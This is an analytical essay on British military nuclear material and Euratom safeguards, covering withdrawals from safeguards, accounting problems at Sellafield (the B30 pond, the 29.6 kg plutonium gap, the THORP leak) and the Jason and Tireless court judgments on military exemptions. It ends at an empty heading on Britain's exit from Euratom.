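The dispute had lasted so long partly because the government would not say how much military material it had. In July 1998, the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review* gave total stocks outside safeguards for the first time. The Arms Control Association called Britain the first nuclear-weapon state to do so. The totals included the material inside warheads and submarine reactors, as a defence minister explained in Hansard.

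The government sent the details to Vienna, in the IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998):

| Material | Declared stock outside safeguards | To be placed under safeguards | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None | 21.9 tonnes |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | Over 9,000 tonnes | Under 6,000 tonnes |

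Britain's declared military plutonium totalled 7.6 tonnes, with 3.51 tonnes in the weapons stock and 4.1 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium at Sellafield. Britain gave up well over half of the total, but nearly all of what it gave up was the reactor-grade material, which the Ministry had never needed. Only 0.3 tonnes was weapons-grade, less than a tenth of the weapons stock. Highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads went to submarine fuel, so it stayed outside safeguards.

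The British government gave conflicting accounts of where the 4.1 tonnes had been. In the statement that the IAEA circulated, it said most of the plutonium was at Sellafield and the rest at Aldermaston. Two years later, the Ministry of Defence said none of it had ever been to Aldermaston. The discrepancy is probably small, but the government had only just counted this plutonium for publication.

Most of the transfer was quick because the material did not have to move. In July and August 1998 the plutonium at Sellafield and about 9,000 tonnes of uranium at five civil sites came under safeguards, according to Hansard. The weapons-grade plutonium had to go from Aldermaston to Sellafield, and by March 2000 only 73 kg of the 300 kg had arrived. Euratom inspectors added the new stock to their routine inspections, and at Sellafield they were present almost continuously.

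The government also promised to do all planned reprocessing and enrichment under safeguards, including the reprocessing of Chapelcross fuel. It would no longer withdraw material from safeguards for use in nuclear weapons. Future withdrawals would cover only small quantities unsuitable for explosives, and the government would publish them.

These were statements of policy, and Britain kept the legal right to withdraw material from safeguards for national security reasons. It also reserved the right to resume production outside safeguards until a treaty banned production for weapons. In 2000 a member of parliament asked whether ministers would seek to delete the withdrawal clause from the agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, and the government answered no (Hansard, *Nuclear Materials Safeguards*).

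### Withdrawals before the promise

In January 1994 a minister reported 571 advance notifications of withdrawals since May 1979, according to Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement*. Most covered material sent to a military site for processing and then returned, or small amounts for research and shielding. By July 1998 the total since the agreement took effect in 1978 had reached 591 (Hansard, 1998).

Withdrawals of plutonium were the most sensitive. The energy minister Alastair Goodlad confirmed in Hansard (1985) that Britain had withdrawn some plutonium from safeguards, but said that it "did not come from civil reactors". He refused to give details, and ministers were still refusing in 1990. In Hansard (1994) the government said there had been 70 notifications involving plutonium since May 1979. It said that, apart from small samples, these were for temporary transfers to or from the civil stock,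 with no net loss of plutonium from safeguards.

The minister's answer of "no net loss" concerns only quantity, so it does not rule out the Ministry of Defence having exchanged lower-grade plutonium for higher-grade. If the Ministry had taken 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium from a safeguarded store and later returned 10 kg of reactor-grade plutonium, the civil accounts would still have balanced, because safeguards count the two grades alike. There is no evidence that this happened.

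According to Hansard (2000), the government placed a paper listing past withdrawals by year, material and quantity in the House of Commons Library in July 2000 and promised annual figures from then on. Ten years earlier, ministers had said these details were too sensitive to publish.

### A withdrawal step by step

Since Britain left Euratom, advance notifications have gone to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has run the British safeguards system since the end of 2020. Most of them concern depleted uranium, the dense metal left over from enrichment, which makes good shielding against radiation. A typical case runs like this:

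1. A defence site needs to replace a spent radioactive source, and a civil company has a suitable transport container with depleted uranium in its walls. The uranium counts as nuclear material, so it is in the civil accounts.
2. ONR receives a notification that the uranium will leave safeguards, and approves it.
3. The container enters the defence site, and the uranium leaves the civil accounts.
4. Workers replace the source. The container goes back to the civil company, and the uranium returns to the accounts.
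5. ONR includes the withdrawal in its annual report to the IAEA and in a list that it publishes.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)* has 29 notifications:

| Notifications | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 408 kg of depleted uranium, with a trace of thorium in one case | Shielding containers, withdrawn temporarily |
| 1 | 5 g of uranium | Analysis or instrument calibration |
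| 2 | Less than 1 mg of plutonium and uranium in total, with a trace of thorium in one case | Analysis or instrument calibration |

Britain withdrew no enriched uranium in 2025. The 408 kg of depleted uranium is large by mass compared with the other entries, but it equals only about 0.02 effective kilograms (408 × 0.00005) under safeguards. Military sites buy the tiny samples from civil suppliers because no installation outside safeguards has material in those quantities and forms.

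Other recent years are similar. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Withdrawals for 2024 (from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2024)* lists 33 notifications for 586 kg of depleted uranium. The largest recent plutonium entry, 43.85 g, is in the regulator's *Withdrawals for 2022 (from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2022)*. At that rate, withdrawing 8 kg would take more than 180 years. Judging by the lists, Britain has kept its 1998 promise.

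The number of notifications is a poor guide to their importance. Britain made at most 20 between January 1994 and July 1998, fewer than in 2025. One notification for 50 kg of plutonium would matter far more than a thousand for shielding containers. The 408 kg may also overstate the amount of metal involved, because a container that made three trips could be counted three times.

The lists also omit details that would help an outsider check them. They do not name the companies or the defence sites, or show when each container came back. Hansard (2000) records a minister naming the companies and sites for the withdrawals of 1997 to 1999. The receiving sites included Aldermaston and the naval base at Devonport. ONR publishes the lists after the year has ended, so parliament cannot use them to question a withdrawal in advance.

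A list of withdrawals covers only material that starts on the civil side. It excludes the 3.2 tonnes of plutonium and 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that Britain kept outside safeguards in 1998. If the Ministry of Defence made a new warhead with plutonium from an old one, that would not count as a withdrawal. The list would also omit any removal that was not notified, and inspectors would have to find it in the accounts of the civil plant that had lost the material.

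### The Nuclear Fuels Programme

Shielding containers put little strain on the boundary between civil and military material, but the Ministry of Defence's Nuclear Fuels Programme could put more. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reports in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* that it is advising the Ministry and the energy department on how the programme's projects can meet domestic rules and Britain's international safeguards obligations. The report does not describe the projects. ONR's involvement suggests that some of them may affect civil sites or material, although it may only be advising on where the boundary lies.

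British submarines have used highly enriched uranium, which the government could supply from its existing stock in 1998. If the programme involves making new submarine fuel and Britain enriches the uranium in a civil plant, the uranium would be under safeguards until Britain withdrew it for the navy. Withdrawing hundreds of kilograms would break the promise to withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for explosives, even if all of it went into submarine reactors.

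The Ministry could instead build its own enrichment plant outside safeguards. That would end the practice, announced in 1998, of doing all planned enrichment under safeguards, which the government reserved the right to do. A plant serving both civil and military customers would bring back the difficulties of mixed installations, this time without Euratom inspectors.

These choices would also affect what the public could learn. ONR's annual list should show any enriched uranium that Britain withdrew from a civil plant. But uranium enriched in a military plant would never enter the civil accounts, so the military stock could grow while the list showed no withdrawals of enriched uranium.

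## Sellafield: what the inspectors could compel

Nobody can detect a removal from an unmeasured stock, so a list of withdrawals is only as reliable as the accounts behind it. The European Commission twice found that accounting at Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, broke Euratom's rules. In 2004 it ordered the British government to deal with an old storage pond, and in 2006 it warned the operator about its records. Britain did not claim the defence exemption in either case, so the two disputes are a fair test of whether Euratom could enforce its rules on civil material inside a nuclear-weapon state.

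### Why nobody could count the fuel in B30

B30 is a set of open-air concrete ponds that opened in 1959–60. Workers there stored spent Magnox fuel under water and stripped off its metal cladding before reprocessing. Bellona, an environmental group, traces the pond's decline to an accident at the reprocessing plant in 1974. During the long shutdown that followed, fuel stayed in the water too long and its cladding corroded. The corrosion raised radiation levels and clouded the water, which slowed the stripping and kept the remaining fuel in the pond even longer. A minister told parliament that fuel continued to arrive until 1992 (Hansard, 2004).

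To check the B30 pond, inspectors would have had to identify old, unlabelled fuel through water full of algae. Some of the fuel had crumbled into sludge on the floor, and radiation limited each person's working time to less than an hour a day. The site's operator, BNFL, estimated that the pond held about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, including 400 kg in the sludge, according to Greenpeace's *B30 Main Points*, which summarises the Commission's case. That is more than 160 significant quantities of 8 kg, 50 of them in the sludge.

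Euratom's inspectors first visited the pond in 1986. After every inspection they told BNFL that they could not reach a satisfactory conclusion.

The radiation that kept inspectors away would also have stopped most thieves, but BNFL, the operator, had the equipment to move the fuel. It could in principle have reprocessed some of the fuel years earlier while still recording it as being in the pond. There is no evidence that this happened, but the inspectors had no measurement that could rule it out. Some of the fuel was of military origin, probably from Calder Hall and Chapelcross, which made the question more awkward.

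### The directive of March 2004

On 30 March 2004 the Commission used Article 82, which lets it order a member state to end an infringement by a set date. It found that BNFL had broken the rules on both accounting and inspectors' access to the material (European Commission, *Nuclear safeguards*, press release, 2004). Britain had until 1 June to submit an action plan. (An Irish minister later misdated the order to March 2003.) Loyola de Palacio, the energy commissioner, said the problem "calls into question the credibility of our safeguards" (quoted in *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines*, The Irish Times).

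The sanctions against operators would have been little use at B30. The most severe is the removal of nuclear material, and nobody yet knew how to do that safely there. The British government, however, owned BNFL and could pay for the work.

Britain submitted a plan on the day it was due, but the Commission rejected it. Hopkins reported for the environmental news service edie that the competent British authorities had not formally approved the plan. It also contained no details of the necessary safety licences and no adequate financing plan. In *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*, Mahony quotes De Palacio's summary: "no clear timetable, no detail . . . no money". On 3 September 2004 the Commission announced that it would refer Britain to the Court of Justice.

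The British government replied that it had never denied inspectors access. It told parliament that they had spent some 2,400 days in Britain in 2002, about half of them at Sellafield (Hansard 2004). It also admitted that dose limits restricted access to the B30 pond and that poor visibility hindered verification. Britain had let the inspectors in, as Article 81 requires, but access alone did not enable them to determine how much plutonium was in the pond.

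The Commission was willing to drop the court action if Britain agreed to a clear timetable. Talks were continuing in October 2005, according to the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas, 2005). The European Commission's *Summary of Commission activities carried out in 2007* (2008) reports that the Commission was still monitoring progress under the directive and does not mention a judgment. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission ever lodged the case.

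It is hard to credit the directive with the clean-up, because the British safety regulator had acted first. The regulator complained in 2000 that BNFL was giving the pond too little priority, and issued an improvement notice in 2001. By July 2003 it had required BNFL to retrieve and treat 90% of the sludge by 2010, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (2003). The directive probably mattered more for measurement, since a safety regulator wants the sludge out of a decaying pond and has less reason to care how much plutonium each container holds. BNFL had shown Euratom a ten-year retrieval plan in March 2003, and the inspectors had objected to its methods for measuring the material.

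The Commission was also slow, with eighteen years passing between the first inspection and the directive. Greenpeace complained in *EC forces BNFL to clean up dangerous waste* that during this period the Commission had repeatedly assured the European Parliament that all was well at Sellafield.

### Thirty kilograms of plutonium

Sellafield was in the news again in February 2005 because its annual accounts showed 29.6 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for, meaning that the books recorded 29.6 kg more than the operator had measured. The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK* gives the exact figure, which most reports rounded to 30 kg.

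Some gap is normal at a reprocessing plant. According to edie, the operator said the gap was about 0.5% of the plant's throughput, within an accepted uncertainty of up to 1%. This allows a rough estimate of the throughput, and of what a 1% error would mean:

29.6 kg ÷ 0.005 = 5,920 kg

5,920 kg × 0.01 = 59 kg

An error of 59 kg is more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 59 kg, the plant would show a surplus or shortfall of at least 29.6 kg in about six years out of ten, even if it lost no plutonium.

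The operator and the government both said that nothing was missing. In the Huddersfield Examiner's *Plant loses plutonium*, a company spokeswoman called the reported loss "a book figure" and blamed complex measuring procedures. *Sellafield 'lost' 30kg of plutonium* reports that the trade department also blamed a new accounting system. These explanations differ because measurement error recurs every year, whereas a change of system should cause a single jump.

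The earlier accounts partly support the operator. The gap had been 19 kg the year before and about 50 kg in total over the past decade. If the decade included the two latest years, the gaps in the other eight years almost cancelled out, as random errors tend to do. Two shortages in a row could still be due to chance or to an instrument with a constant bias.

*Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) reports that the plutonium may never have existed except as an accounting error. Frank Barnaby, who had worked at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory, told Ball that this was not the point. The arithmetic supports Barnaby's concern. With a yearly error of 59 kg, the random uncertainty over ten years would be 59 × √10, or about 187 kg. A total gap of 50 kg is well within that range, so a theft of that size could pass as measurement error. For a yearly loss of 8 kg to amount to even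 two standard deviations, the plant would have to measure throughput to within about 0.07%, roughly fifteen times better than the 1% standard.

Newspapers wrote that 30 kg of plutonium was enough for seven or eight bombs, which assumes about 4 kg each. It is less than four of the IAEA's "significant quantities". Neither figure is evidence that anyone took the material.

### The leak at THORP

Two months later, accounting at Sellafield did reveal a real loss. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) cut up spent fuel from British and foreign power stations and dissolved it in nitric acid. A centrifuge removed fragments of metal, and the liquid then flowed into an accountancy tank, where the operator measured how much uranium and plutonium it contained. A pipe broke just above this tank, so liquid drained onto the floor before anyone measured it.

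The leak had begun before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The pipe broke off completely in January 2005. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, which covers the findings of the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that accounting calculations revealed the problem in April because the amounts entering and leaving the plant differed. On 20 April a camera showed the liquid on the floor. By then 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The plutonium amounted to 20 significant quantities.

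THORP's safety case, the operator's formal argument that the plant was safe, had assumed that staff would detect such a leak within days, but it took them at least eight months. The shortfall must have been growing in the accounting data for much of that time, although the January break would have made it far easier to see. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that operators made the leak worse by failing to monitor the plant's process indicators. The operator's inquiry found that staff thought of THORP as a new plant and did not expect it to leak.

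Accounting led staff to a leak that they had missed in the plant's other data, but it was far too slow to safeguard against diversion. It took eight months, while the IAEA assumes that plutonium in spent fuel can be turned into weapon components in one to three. The leaked plutonium was safe from diversion because it lay in a sealed, heavily shielded cell that people could not enter. If someone had piped it out of the cell, the accounts would have shown the shortage no sooner, and inspectors would have had to rely on cameras and radiation monitors to detect the removal.

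The leak was not the source of the 29.6 kg. The operator published that figure for the previous financial year, which ended before the known start of the leak. A leak before the accountancy tank would also appear mainly as a difference between the plutonium expected from the fuel and the amount measured in the tank.

### The warning of 2006

On 15 February 2006 the Commission issued a formal warning to the site's operator, by then called British Nuclear Group Sellafield. A warning is the mildest of the four sanctions in Article 83. The European Commission's *Decision 2006/626* (2006) covers accounting and reporting across the site, including THORP, and does not find that any material was lost or diverted. A Commission spokesman told edie that the 30 kg discrepancy had not directly prompted the warning.

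The company was supposed to correct its procedures within four months and show within another six that the corrections worked. These periods were to start when the decision appeared in the *Official Journal*, on 19 September 2006. But the company had challenged the warning in court on 27 April, and under the treaty an appeal suspends a sanction. The appeal therefore suspended the warning after ten weeks in force, before either deadline had started to run.

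The two sides then paused the court case and negotiated. The European Commission's summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), describes regular meetings, an agreed list of improvements and a broader programme that the company drew up itself. Commission staff checked the results at Sellafield, and the Commission withdrew the warning on 3 August 2009. The company improved its accounting, but this took three and a half years and happened under an agreement it had helped to write.

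British bodies punished the leak itself faster and more heavily. On 16 October 2006 a criminal court fined the operator £500,000 in a case brought by the Health and Safety Executive, according to *British Nuclear Group court case transcript and sentence*. The Independent's *Nuclear firms fined £4m for safety lapses that led to radioactive leaks* reports that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owned the site, imposed a further £2 million penalty. These penalties were for poor safety, over which the Commission had little power. The state owned the company, so much of the money only moved between public bodies.

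### Advanced Nuclear Fuels, 1990

The Commission had once imposed a much stronger sanction over a much smaller quantity of material. In May 1990 workers at the Advanced Nuclear Fuels plant in Lingen, Germany, left a pallet still holding three boxes of low-enriched uranium beside some empty containers and forgot about it. Another employee assumed that the containers were empty and replaced their radioactivity labels with labels marking them as empty. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg and by air to Seattle. Staff at the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington, discovered it during a routine radiation check on 15 May, and the German company told the Commission the next day.

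The boxes held about 147 kg of uranium oxide, enriched to between 2.7% and 3.95%. Even if the whole weight counted as uranium, this was less than 0.2 effective kilograms:

49.84 × 0.027² + 97.15 × 0.0395² ≈ 0.19

The Commission accepted that this was an accident and not diversion, but its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) calls the infringement too serious for a warning, because the company had exported enriched uranium without notice and had not realised that it was gone. The Commission put the company under outside administration for four months, the maximum allowed. The administrators dealt only with safeguards, but within that field they could see any document and give orders to the management.

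Germany agreed to the choice of administrators on 15 August, and they started work on 21 August. The company appealed on 6 October, which suspended the sanction. It argued that it had already tightened its checks and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, but it did not ask the administrators to leave. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) restored the sanction on 7 December, two weeks before it was due to end. If the company had resisted, the administrators would have lost about half their four months.

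The difference between the sanctions at Lingen and Sellafield looks unfair, but it does not prove that the Commission went easy on Britain because it had nuclear weapons. The German company lost some control over its own management because of three misplaced boxes, while the British one received a warning for accounting failures across a site that handled tonnes of plutonium. Administrators could fix the problem at Lingen in four months by changing labels, checks and computer records. At Sellafield, an administrator could not have cleared the cloudy water in B30, and the improvements took years.

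State ownership probably mattered more. Germany only had to accept administrators in a private company with an American parent, whereas Britain would have had to accept them in a company it owned. The Commission could have withdrawn nuclear material without Britain's consent, but that might have halted a plant with foreign customers, and the Commission would still have needed Britain's help to move the plutonium.

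### What enforcement relied on

The Commission could make Britain answer for Sellafield in public and keep up the pressure for years. It could not make the government spend money by a certain date without going to court, and it preferred a negotiated timetable to a judgment. Britain also had reasons to cooperate apart from the treaty's sanctions. Its own safety regulator wanted B30 emptied, Ireland was complaining about the site, and the operator was bidding for decommissioning contracts. A government that wanted to hide material would have had much less reason to negotiate, and neither dispute tested what the Commission could do in that case.

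In its report on 2007, the Commission said it was satisfied that nobody in the member states had diverted nuclear material from its declared use. The same report shows that the Commission was still negotiating over Sellafield's accounts and monitoring progress at the B30 pond. Inspectors had not been able to measure the plutonium in that pond, so the Commission can only have meant that they had found no sign of diversion there.

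## The Jason and Tireless cases: the Court on military reactors

During the same years, the Commission and Britain were arguing in court over whether the Euratom treaty covered military nuclear sites at all, although nobody disputed that its rules covered the civil fuel at Sellafield. The Jason case concerned waste from a naval training reactor in London, and the Tireless case concerned emergency advice for the people of Gibraltar while the navy repaired a submarine there. Both arose under the treaty's rules on health protection, not safeguards, but the Court of Justice ruled on the scope of the whole treaty. Its ruling went well beyond the wording of Article 84.

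The question was almost as old as Euratom. Vogelaar's *Defining the Scope of the Euratom Treaty* (February 1959) set out the treaty's peaceful and military limits for the members of the Commission. Verdú Baeza (*TJCE*, 2006) finds it surprising that nobody put the question so clearly to the Court before the Jason case, despite the controversy over French nuclear tests.

### Marchiori and Devonport

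An English judge ruled on the question first. In March 2000 the Environment Agency authorised the disposal of radioactive waste from Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain makes and services its Trident warheads. Emanuela Marchiori, who lived in nearby Reading, and a company set up by anti-nuclear campaigners challenged the decision. They relied partly on a radiation protection rule called justification, which requires that the benefits of any practice that exposes people to radiation outweigh the harm. The agency had applied this test as a matter of policy, but had counted the nuclear deterrent as one of the benefits.

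Mr Justice Turner dismissed the challenge on 29 March 2001. CMS, the law firm that represented the operator of the two sites, reports in *Trident nuclear missiles and environment law* that he said it was "not in any sensible manner properly to be accepted" that Euratom applied to military uses. The justification test therefore had no legal force at Aldermaston. He was so sure Euratom did not apply that he declined to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court of Appeal also ruled against the campaigners in *Marchiori v The Environment Agency* in January 2002.

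The Commission rejected Turner's ruling in a written answer in September 2001. The British government told parliament that it noted the Commission's views but still held that the treaty did not apply to military activities (Hansard (2001)).

The Commission then pursued Britain over several military sites. In April 2003 it sent Britain a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before court action, over radioactive waste at Devonport, the dockyard in south-west England that refits and refuels nuclear submarines (Agence Europe (2003)). In October it decided to take the case to the Court. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice for failing to apply* (2003) quotes no British official, but a Commission spokesman said Britain's position was that official secrecy covered military waste. The spokesman replied that the treaty's health chapter applied to both civil and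 military waste. In October 2004 the Commission issued another reasoned opinion, over waste from Aldermaston and Burghfield (Agence Europe (2004)). The Jason judgment removed the legal basis for both complaints.

### The arguments over Jason

The Ministry of Defence ran the Jason reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996 to train personnel and do research for its nuclear submarines. Jason produced 10 kW, about the power of an electric shower, so the dispute was probably more about principle than about danger to Britain's neighbours.

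Under Article 37 of the treaty, a member state must give the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste. The Commission uses the data to judge whether the plan could contaminate the water, soil or airspace of another member state. Britain refused to supply the data for Jason, and the Commission sued in Case C-61/03.

According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Commission argued that the protection of the public from radiation was indivisible. Contaminated water does the same harm whether it comes from a military or a civil reactor, so a rule meant to protect neighbouring countries had to cover both. The Court had given this argument some support in 1991, when it stressed the need for coherent and effective protection against ionising radiation whatever its source.

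Article 84 also supports the Commission's argument. It exempts certain defence material from safeguards, and the health chapter contains no similar clause. If the drafters had believed that all military activity was already outside the treaty, they would have had little reason to exempt part of it.

Britain replied that the treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy. France, which had an obvious interest in the same answer, joined the case on Britain's side. Both governments compared the Euratom treaty with the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same six states had signed on the same day. The latter contained exceptions that could protect national defence. Article 223, for example, allowed a government to withhold information if it considered that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Euratom treaty had no such clause. Britain and France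 argued that no government would have silently given up control over something as sensitive as military nuclear technology, so the drafters must have left the subject out of the treaty.

Before the judges decided, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed gave an independent opinion advising them to find against Britain. He thought the treaty's rules covered military reactors that were not essential to defence, such as the one at Greenwich. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, on this reading, governments would have had to disclose data about decommissioning military reactors unless disclosure compromised "the essential interests of national security". Geelhoed also thought Britain had broken its obligations by refusing to negotiate with the Commission.

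Geelhoed's approach would have required someone to decide, case by case, which information was too sensitive. This would probably have been easy for Jason but could have been much harder for a submarine reactor, because details of the waste can reveal how the reactor works, and a court reviewing the claim might have had to examine the secret information.

### The judgment of 12 April 2005

The Court usually follows its advocates general, but the thirteen judges of its Grand Chamber rejected Geelhoed's advice. Their reasoning had four main steps:

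1. The treaty's preamble refers to peace, prosperity and the peaceful development of atomic energy. The Court took this to show that the treaty was non-military in character.
2. The Economic Community treaty has exceptions that protect national defence, and the Euratom treaty has none of this kind. This was the comparison Britain and France had made, set out in paragraph 30.
3. If the treaty applied to military installations, research programmes and other military activities, it could compromise the essential defence interests of member states.
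4. The absence of exceptions therefore meant that military activities were outside the treaty altogether (paragraph 36).

Article 37 therefore did not oblige Britain to provide the data. The Court dismissed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs.

The fourth step is the most questionable. Normally, a law without an exception applies to everyone it describes. Article 37 refers to "any plan" for disposing of radioactive waste, which on its face includes the navy's. The Court drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of an exception because it assumed that the six governments would have insisted on one if they had thought the rule could apply to their armed forces.

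The 1956 negotiations only partly support this assumption. Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, the French defence minister, had warned that the treaty's chapters, including the one on health protection, would affect the weapons programme unless the text provided otherwise. He evidently did not think the treaty's peaceful purpose would be enough to stop it from applying to weapons.

However, Bourgès-Maunoury's government accepted a health chapter without an exception only months after he had called health protection a problem. He may have concluded that the general rules would do no harm, or the government may have given up on the point. The record suggests that the meaning of the treaty's silence was unclear in 1957, and the Court later interpreted it in favour of the military.

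### What Article 84 is for

The judgment makes Article 84, in the safeguards chapter, hard to explain. If the treaty never applied to military activity, the article appears to exempt material from rules that already did not cover it. Lawyers usually avoid interpretations that make a clause redundant.

The Court's premise that the Euratom Treaty has no exception for defence is also hard to accept literally, since Article 84 refers to "defence requirements". The premise makes more sense if the Court meant a general exception that a government can invoke across a whole field, like Article 223 of the EEC Treaty. Article 84 is much narrower, because it exempts only some material, at certain stages, and only from safeguards.

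If a military purpose were enough to exclude material from safeguards, Article 84 would not need to require that the material be specially processed, or stored in a military establishment under an operational plan. These detailed conditions suggest that the article was not added merely to reassure governments that wanted the exclusion in writing.

A better explanation is that Article 84 marks the point at which material stops being civil. Uranium or plutonium can begin in a power company's accounts and end up in a warhead, so inspectors need to know when to stop following it. A training reactor does not raise this problem, because it belongs to the navy from the start. On this reading, Article 84 still has a purpose after the Jason judgment.

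The two rules can still conflict. Suppose a civil reprocessing plant has separated 10 kg of plutonium for warheads and is storing it until the army collects it. Read literally, Article 84 leaves this plutonium under inspection. Under the Jason judgment, a government could argue that storing it is a military activity and therefore outside the treaty. The Commission could answer that the specific rule for nuclear material should prevail over a general principle the Court developed in a case about waste. That answer was plausible in 2005, but the next judgment weakened it.

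### HMS Tireless at Gibraltar

The nuclear-powered submarine HMS Tireless reached Gibraltar in May 2000 with a cracked pipe in its reactor's cooling circuit. The navy had not classified the port as suitable for nuclear repairs, so it changed the classification after the submarine docked. British rules for such repairs required a protective zone with a ten-kilometre radius. Verdú Baeza points out that most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, where the British precautions did not apply.

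Environmental groups on both sides of the border complained to the Commission. Britain told the Commission that the treaty did not cover military uses, but said it had in any case made an emergency plan available in Gibraltar's public library. Verdú Baeza looked for the plan in the libraries open to the public there and could not find it.

In February 2004 the Commission sued Britain in Case C-65/04, under a 1989 directive that requires governments to tell people in advance what to do in a radiological emergency. France again supported Britain. Spain usually takes part in cases that affect Gibraltar but stayed out of this one. Verdú Baeza attributes this to the good relations between the British and Spanish governments when the submarine arrived.

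Geelhoed considered whether the Jason judgment might apply only to Article 37, since the directive rested on Article 31, which covers basic standards for protecting health. He rejected this distinction because the Court had excluded military activities from the treaty as a whole.

He also contrasted data on military waste, which might let an expert work out how a reactor was designed, with the directive's requirements, which covered only general advice about radiation and emergencies. Britain could have complied by posting its emergency plan to the residents of Gibraltar, and it is hard to see how that would have endangered national defence. But Geelhoed thought the Court had deliberately chosen a categorical rule, and on 1 December 2005 he advised it to dismiss the case (Times Higher Education's *Luxembourg, 1 December 2005* (2005)).

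The Court did so in a short judgment on 9 March 2006. It said that only the military origin of the nuclear energy was relevant (paragraph 23), and that military uses fell outside all the treaty's provisions (paragraph 26). A directive cannot reach further than the treaty article it is based on, so the directive did not require Britain to inform the public about the repair.

By the Tireless judgment of 2006, the rule had moved far from its justification. The Court had reasoned in 2005 that the treaty could compromise essential defence interests, but it now applied the exclusion to information that a government would want the public to have, without asking whether disclosure could do any harm.

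### Criticism and the other treaty

Grunwald (2010), in *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts*, regrets both judgments. The treaty requires uniform safety standards for the population and workers, and he argues that there cannot be separate bodies of radiation law for military and civil sources. He adds that people may not know which kind of source they are dealing with. Monitoring staff who detect radioactive caesium in a river, for instance, may not be able to tell whether it came from a power station or a dockyard.

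His criticism is strong as an argument about health, and it fits the Court's December 2002 decision on nuclear safety. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court refused in that decision "to draw an artificial distinction" between protecting public health and the safety of radiation sources. The criticism is weaker as an argument about what the signatories agreed, because governments can choose to protect people unevenly.

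In both judgments, the Court said that protecting people and the environment from military nuclear hazards remained vitally important, and that the Community might be able to act under the EC treaty, the successor to the Economic Community treaty, rather than the Euratom treaty (paragraph 44 in Jason, paragraph 28 in Tireless). Grunwald quotes this suggestion with a "[sic]" after the name of the EC treaty.

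Legislating under the other treaty probably would not help much. In 1991 the Court had ruled that protection against radioactive contamination should be based on Article 31 of the Euratom treaty, the article it now declared inapplicable. A new measure would also need the support of governments in the Council, and France and Britain had both just fought to avoid such duties. Finally, the other treaty contains the defence exceptions that the Court had found missing from Euratom. A government relying on one of these would at least have to invoke it for a particular measure, whereas under the Jason judgment it did not have to invoke anything.

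Geelhoed noted that states must still report the overall level of radioactivity in the air, water and soil, including any from military sources. The Commission can therefore learn about contamination from a naval dockyard once it is in the environment, but it has no right under Article 37 to examine the disposal plan beforehand.

National authorities can still regulate military sites under their own laws. The Environment Agency's authorisations for Aldermaston in 2000 generally set lower emission limits than before. British law gave people in Spain no comparable protection, so they had to rely on diplomacy. The British and Spanish foreign ministries exchanged letters that still allowed Britain to repair nuclear submarines at Gibraltar. The second letter was dated the day before the Tireless judgment. Verdú Baeza objects that the letters set no clear rules on informing the local population.

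### From material in weapon production to all military activity

The defence exemption had already grown before the judgments, since the European Commission's safeguards regulation of 2005 covered whole installations as well as material. The judgments went further, because they applied to every chapter of the treaty:

| Situation | Article 84, read literally | Safeguards regulation of 2005 | Judgments of 2005 and 2006 |
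|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for warheads, stored at a civil plant | Under safeguards | Exempt once assigned to defence | Arguably outside the treaty |
| Fuel in a naval training reactor | Exempt if specially processed for defence | Exempt once assigned to defence | Outside the treaty |
| Waste plan for that reactor | No exemption from health rules | No exemption from health rules | Outside the treaty |
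| Emergency advice near a submarine under repair | No exemption from health rules | No exemption from health rules | Outside the treaty |

The judgments probably changed little for safeguards inspectors at first, since the regulation already kept them out of military plants. Civil material in mixed installations also remained under the treaty, and the present French rules still guarantee that inspectors can check it. But the judgments strengthened the position of a government that disagrees with the Commission about where the boundary between civil and military lies.

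The Court did not set out a test in either judgment for deciding what counts as military in disputed cases. Nobody doubted that Jason and Tireless belonged to the navy, but the "military origin" test would be harder to apply to a dual-purpose station such as Calder Hall.

British practice did not follow that test either. Grunwald's list of the Commission's Article 37 opinions includes one on dismantling Calder Hall and another on the chimneys of the Windscale reactors, which had made plutonium for Britain's first bombs. The Commission published both in February 2005, two months before the Jason judgment. Britain was therefore cooperating over former weapons reactors in civil hands while refusing to do so over a tiny training reactor that had never made weapons material. Its cooperation depended on how the government classified each site at the time, which gave the government considerable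 influence over the treaty's scope.

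## Britain's exit from Euratom

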